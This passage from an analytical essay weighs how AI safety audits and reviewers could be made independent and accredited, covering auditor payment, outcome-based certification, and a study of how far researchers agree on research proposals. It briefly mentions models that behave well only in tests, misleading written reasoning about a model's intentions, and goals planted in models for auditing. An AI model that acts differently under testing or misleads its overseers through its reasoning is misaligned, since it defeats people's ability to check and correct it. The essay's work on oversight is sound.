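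To keep auditors independent, the plan would make them disclose their financial relationships and would standardise the terms on which companies hire them, so that developers couldn't shop around for lenient auditors. Anyone moving between an AI company and an audit firm would have to wait before starting the new job. METR's ties to laboratory staff suggest how difficult this rule would be in a small field. A two-year wait for a handful of experts could leave some specialities with nobody to do the work.

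The plan doesn't settle who should pay the auditors. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company. Copying the accountants' board would not be enough, because American listed companies still choose and pay their own auditors under its supervision. SOC 2 auditors have the same conflict of interest. If the oversight body assigned the auditors and paid them from a levy on all large developers, a favourable report would at least no longer help an auditor win the next contract.

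Some of the people who wrote the plan would benefit from it, including staff of METR, the model-testing organisation Apollo Research, and the product testing and certification company UL Solutions. The case for a large new market in AI audits therefore comes partly from its likely suppliers. That doesn't make their proposals wrong, and few people outside such organisations know enough to write them.

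### Auditing before there are standards

Cotra doubts that the field is ready for auditing. An auditor needs a definite claim and an agreed way to check it. Cotra argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general to confirm or refute, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine its overseers. Cotra therefore thinks outsiders should behave more like scientists, forming hypotheses about what could go wrong and looking for evidence.

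The disagreement is partly about words. Brundage and colleagues accept that audits need meaningful standards, and an auditor who could redefine the tests and follow up on surprising results would do much of what Cotra wants. But the word "audit" can affect what a customer expects. A scientific investigation may end with open questions and a request for more data, but a customer who has paid for an audit, or relies on one, wants an opinion by a certain date. A firm that sells audits will be under pressure to provide that opinion.

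In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) propose certifying results. They warn that companies may stop improving their processes once they meet minimum standards. They also describe AI as what the economist George Akerlof called a "market for lemons", in which careless developers can undercut careful ones because buyers can't see the difference. Hollow SOC 2 reports undercut thorough ones for the same reason. They cite a survey of 56 venture capital practitioners in which 73% thought companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

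Their certificate would depend on independent evidence of how an AI system affects people once it is in use, including whether it helps them. Such a certificate would be valuable for a hospital's chatbot, because thousands of patients use it and mistakes show up in the records within months. The hospital couldn't use a well-written policy to hide a bad result. The certificate would also avoid much of the problem of models that behave well only in tests, because the evidence would come from ordinary use.

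Past outcomes are a poor guide to the risk of rare catastrophes. If a laboratory had a 1% chance each year of causing one, it would have about a 90% chance of going ten years without one ($0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$), so a certificate based on results would probably miss the risk. Someone therefore has to judge the argument for safety before anything goes wrong. Near misses can help, as the 2026 incidents did, but an investigator must still work out what they imply about a worse case.

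### Can an examiner test this kind of judgment?

To accredit reviewers, an oversight body would need to recognise good judgment about AI safety. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a study of whether AI models could judge research proposals, first had to establish how well people did. Its results suggest that even experienced researchers agree less than an examiner might hope.

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them read each proposal separately, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared which proposals each researcher preferred with the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair.

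Before the discussions, they agreed 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, they agreed 49% of the time overall, but 68% of the time in the 65 of 353 comparisons where the researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion. For the final set, Baig and colleagues kept confident judgments in which the two scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any proposal could appear. They estimate that other researchers would match the chosen answer 77% of the time on the 92 pairs that remained. A more common measure of agreement gives 83% but covers only 50 of those pairs.

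The 77% agreement rate therefore describes the clearest cases. It still shows that the researchers shared some basis for their judgments, because people guessing at random would not have agreed so often, however the pairs were filtered. Some disagreements were trivial, such as one person misreading the text, but others were about how well a technique would work, which reviewers of risk reports also have to judge.

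A simple model shows what this would mean for an exam. Suppose every pair has a right answer, and each researcher finds it with probability $p$, independently of the others. Two researchers then agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Agreement of 77% on the clear cases implies that $p$, the chance that a researcher picks the better proposal, is about 0.87. Agreement of 53% on the original cases implies about 0.62. If an examiner used one researcher's preferences as the answer key, a candidate who was always right would score about 87% on the clear cases but only 62% on the original ones. An ordinary researcher would score 53% on the original cases, and someone guessing would score 50%. The exam would need about 1,100 questions to separate the ordinary researcher from the guesser by two standard errors. With two new proposals in each question, and the six minutes per proposal that the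 study allowed, it would last more than 200 hours.

It is generous to assume that the researchers judged independently, because all ten came from one fellowship programme and one research centre, and people who train together may share the same mistakes. Nobody carried out the proposed projects, so the study can't show that the ones researchers preferred were better. High agreement would suggest shared taste, which is only part of the stable body of knowledge that the National Research Council wanted to see before an occupation professionalised.

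Organisations are already testing for this kind of judgment. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* describes an exercise in which about 394 applicants to the MATS safety fellowship's summer 2026 programme evaluated a hypothetical research direction. The analysis compares their scores with how the fellowship's mentors ranked them. Even a close match would show only that the test predicts the mentors' opinions. Checking two or three years later whose research had held up would be more informative.

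It may be easier to test how well people review a risk report than how well they choose between proposals. An examiner could take a real report, plant a dozen faults in it and give candidates two days to find them. The faults might include a missing answer counted as a "no", two pieces of evidence with the same weakness, and a conclusion that holds only for today's models. The examiner would know the answers, as with a goal planted in a model. Candidates would also find faults that the examiner hadn't planted, and a panel would have to decide whether those were real. Disagreement within the panel about many of them would be a good reason not to make the exam compulsory.

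Reviewers can't delegate the work to a model yet. Claude Fable 5, the best model that Baig and colleagues tested, matched the researchers' answers 60% of the time, and almost all the others were close to chance.

### Whether to accredit the reviewers

The Delve affair is a good argument for accrediting AI auditors. A body that compared auditors' reports from the start, and could bar an auditor who copied them, would protect customers who can't judge the work themselves. It would also protect good auditors from careless rivals who charge less.

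Accreditation could also lock in methods before anyone knows which ones work. If an official manual from early 2026 had told reviewers to judge a model's intentions from its written reasoning, the instruction would have seemed reasonable, but it would have led them to the mistake Anthropic made in July. A researcher who suspected that the reasoning was misleading could have replayed the runs, as Anthropic's researchers did, but an accredited firm that followed the manual would not have needed to. Manuals are also slow to revise, judging by the electric grid expert's estimate that a new standard takes several years.

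The burden of accreditation would fall most heavily on small groups. If the paperwork occupied two people full-time, it would take up about 6% of METR's staff but a negligible share of Accenture's. Large firms also have more experience of being accredited, so they could end up doing most of the reviews even if the people who best understand deceptive models work elsewhere.

Information security is settled enough for an oversight body to require an ordinary qualification from anyone who checks how a laboratory protects its model weights. Alignment is less settled, so the body could begin with rules for reviewers' conduct. Reviewers would register, disclose their funding and personal ties, state what access they had and what the company removed, and publish as much evidence as they could. The body could expel anyone who hid a conflict or signed a report they hadn't written, while leaving honest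 reviewers free to choose their methods. It could also pay two teams to review the same risk report separately and publish their disagreements, which would show how much of the subject was ready for a common method.
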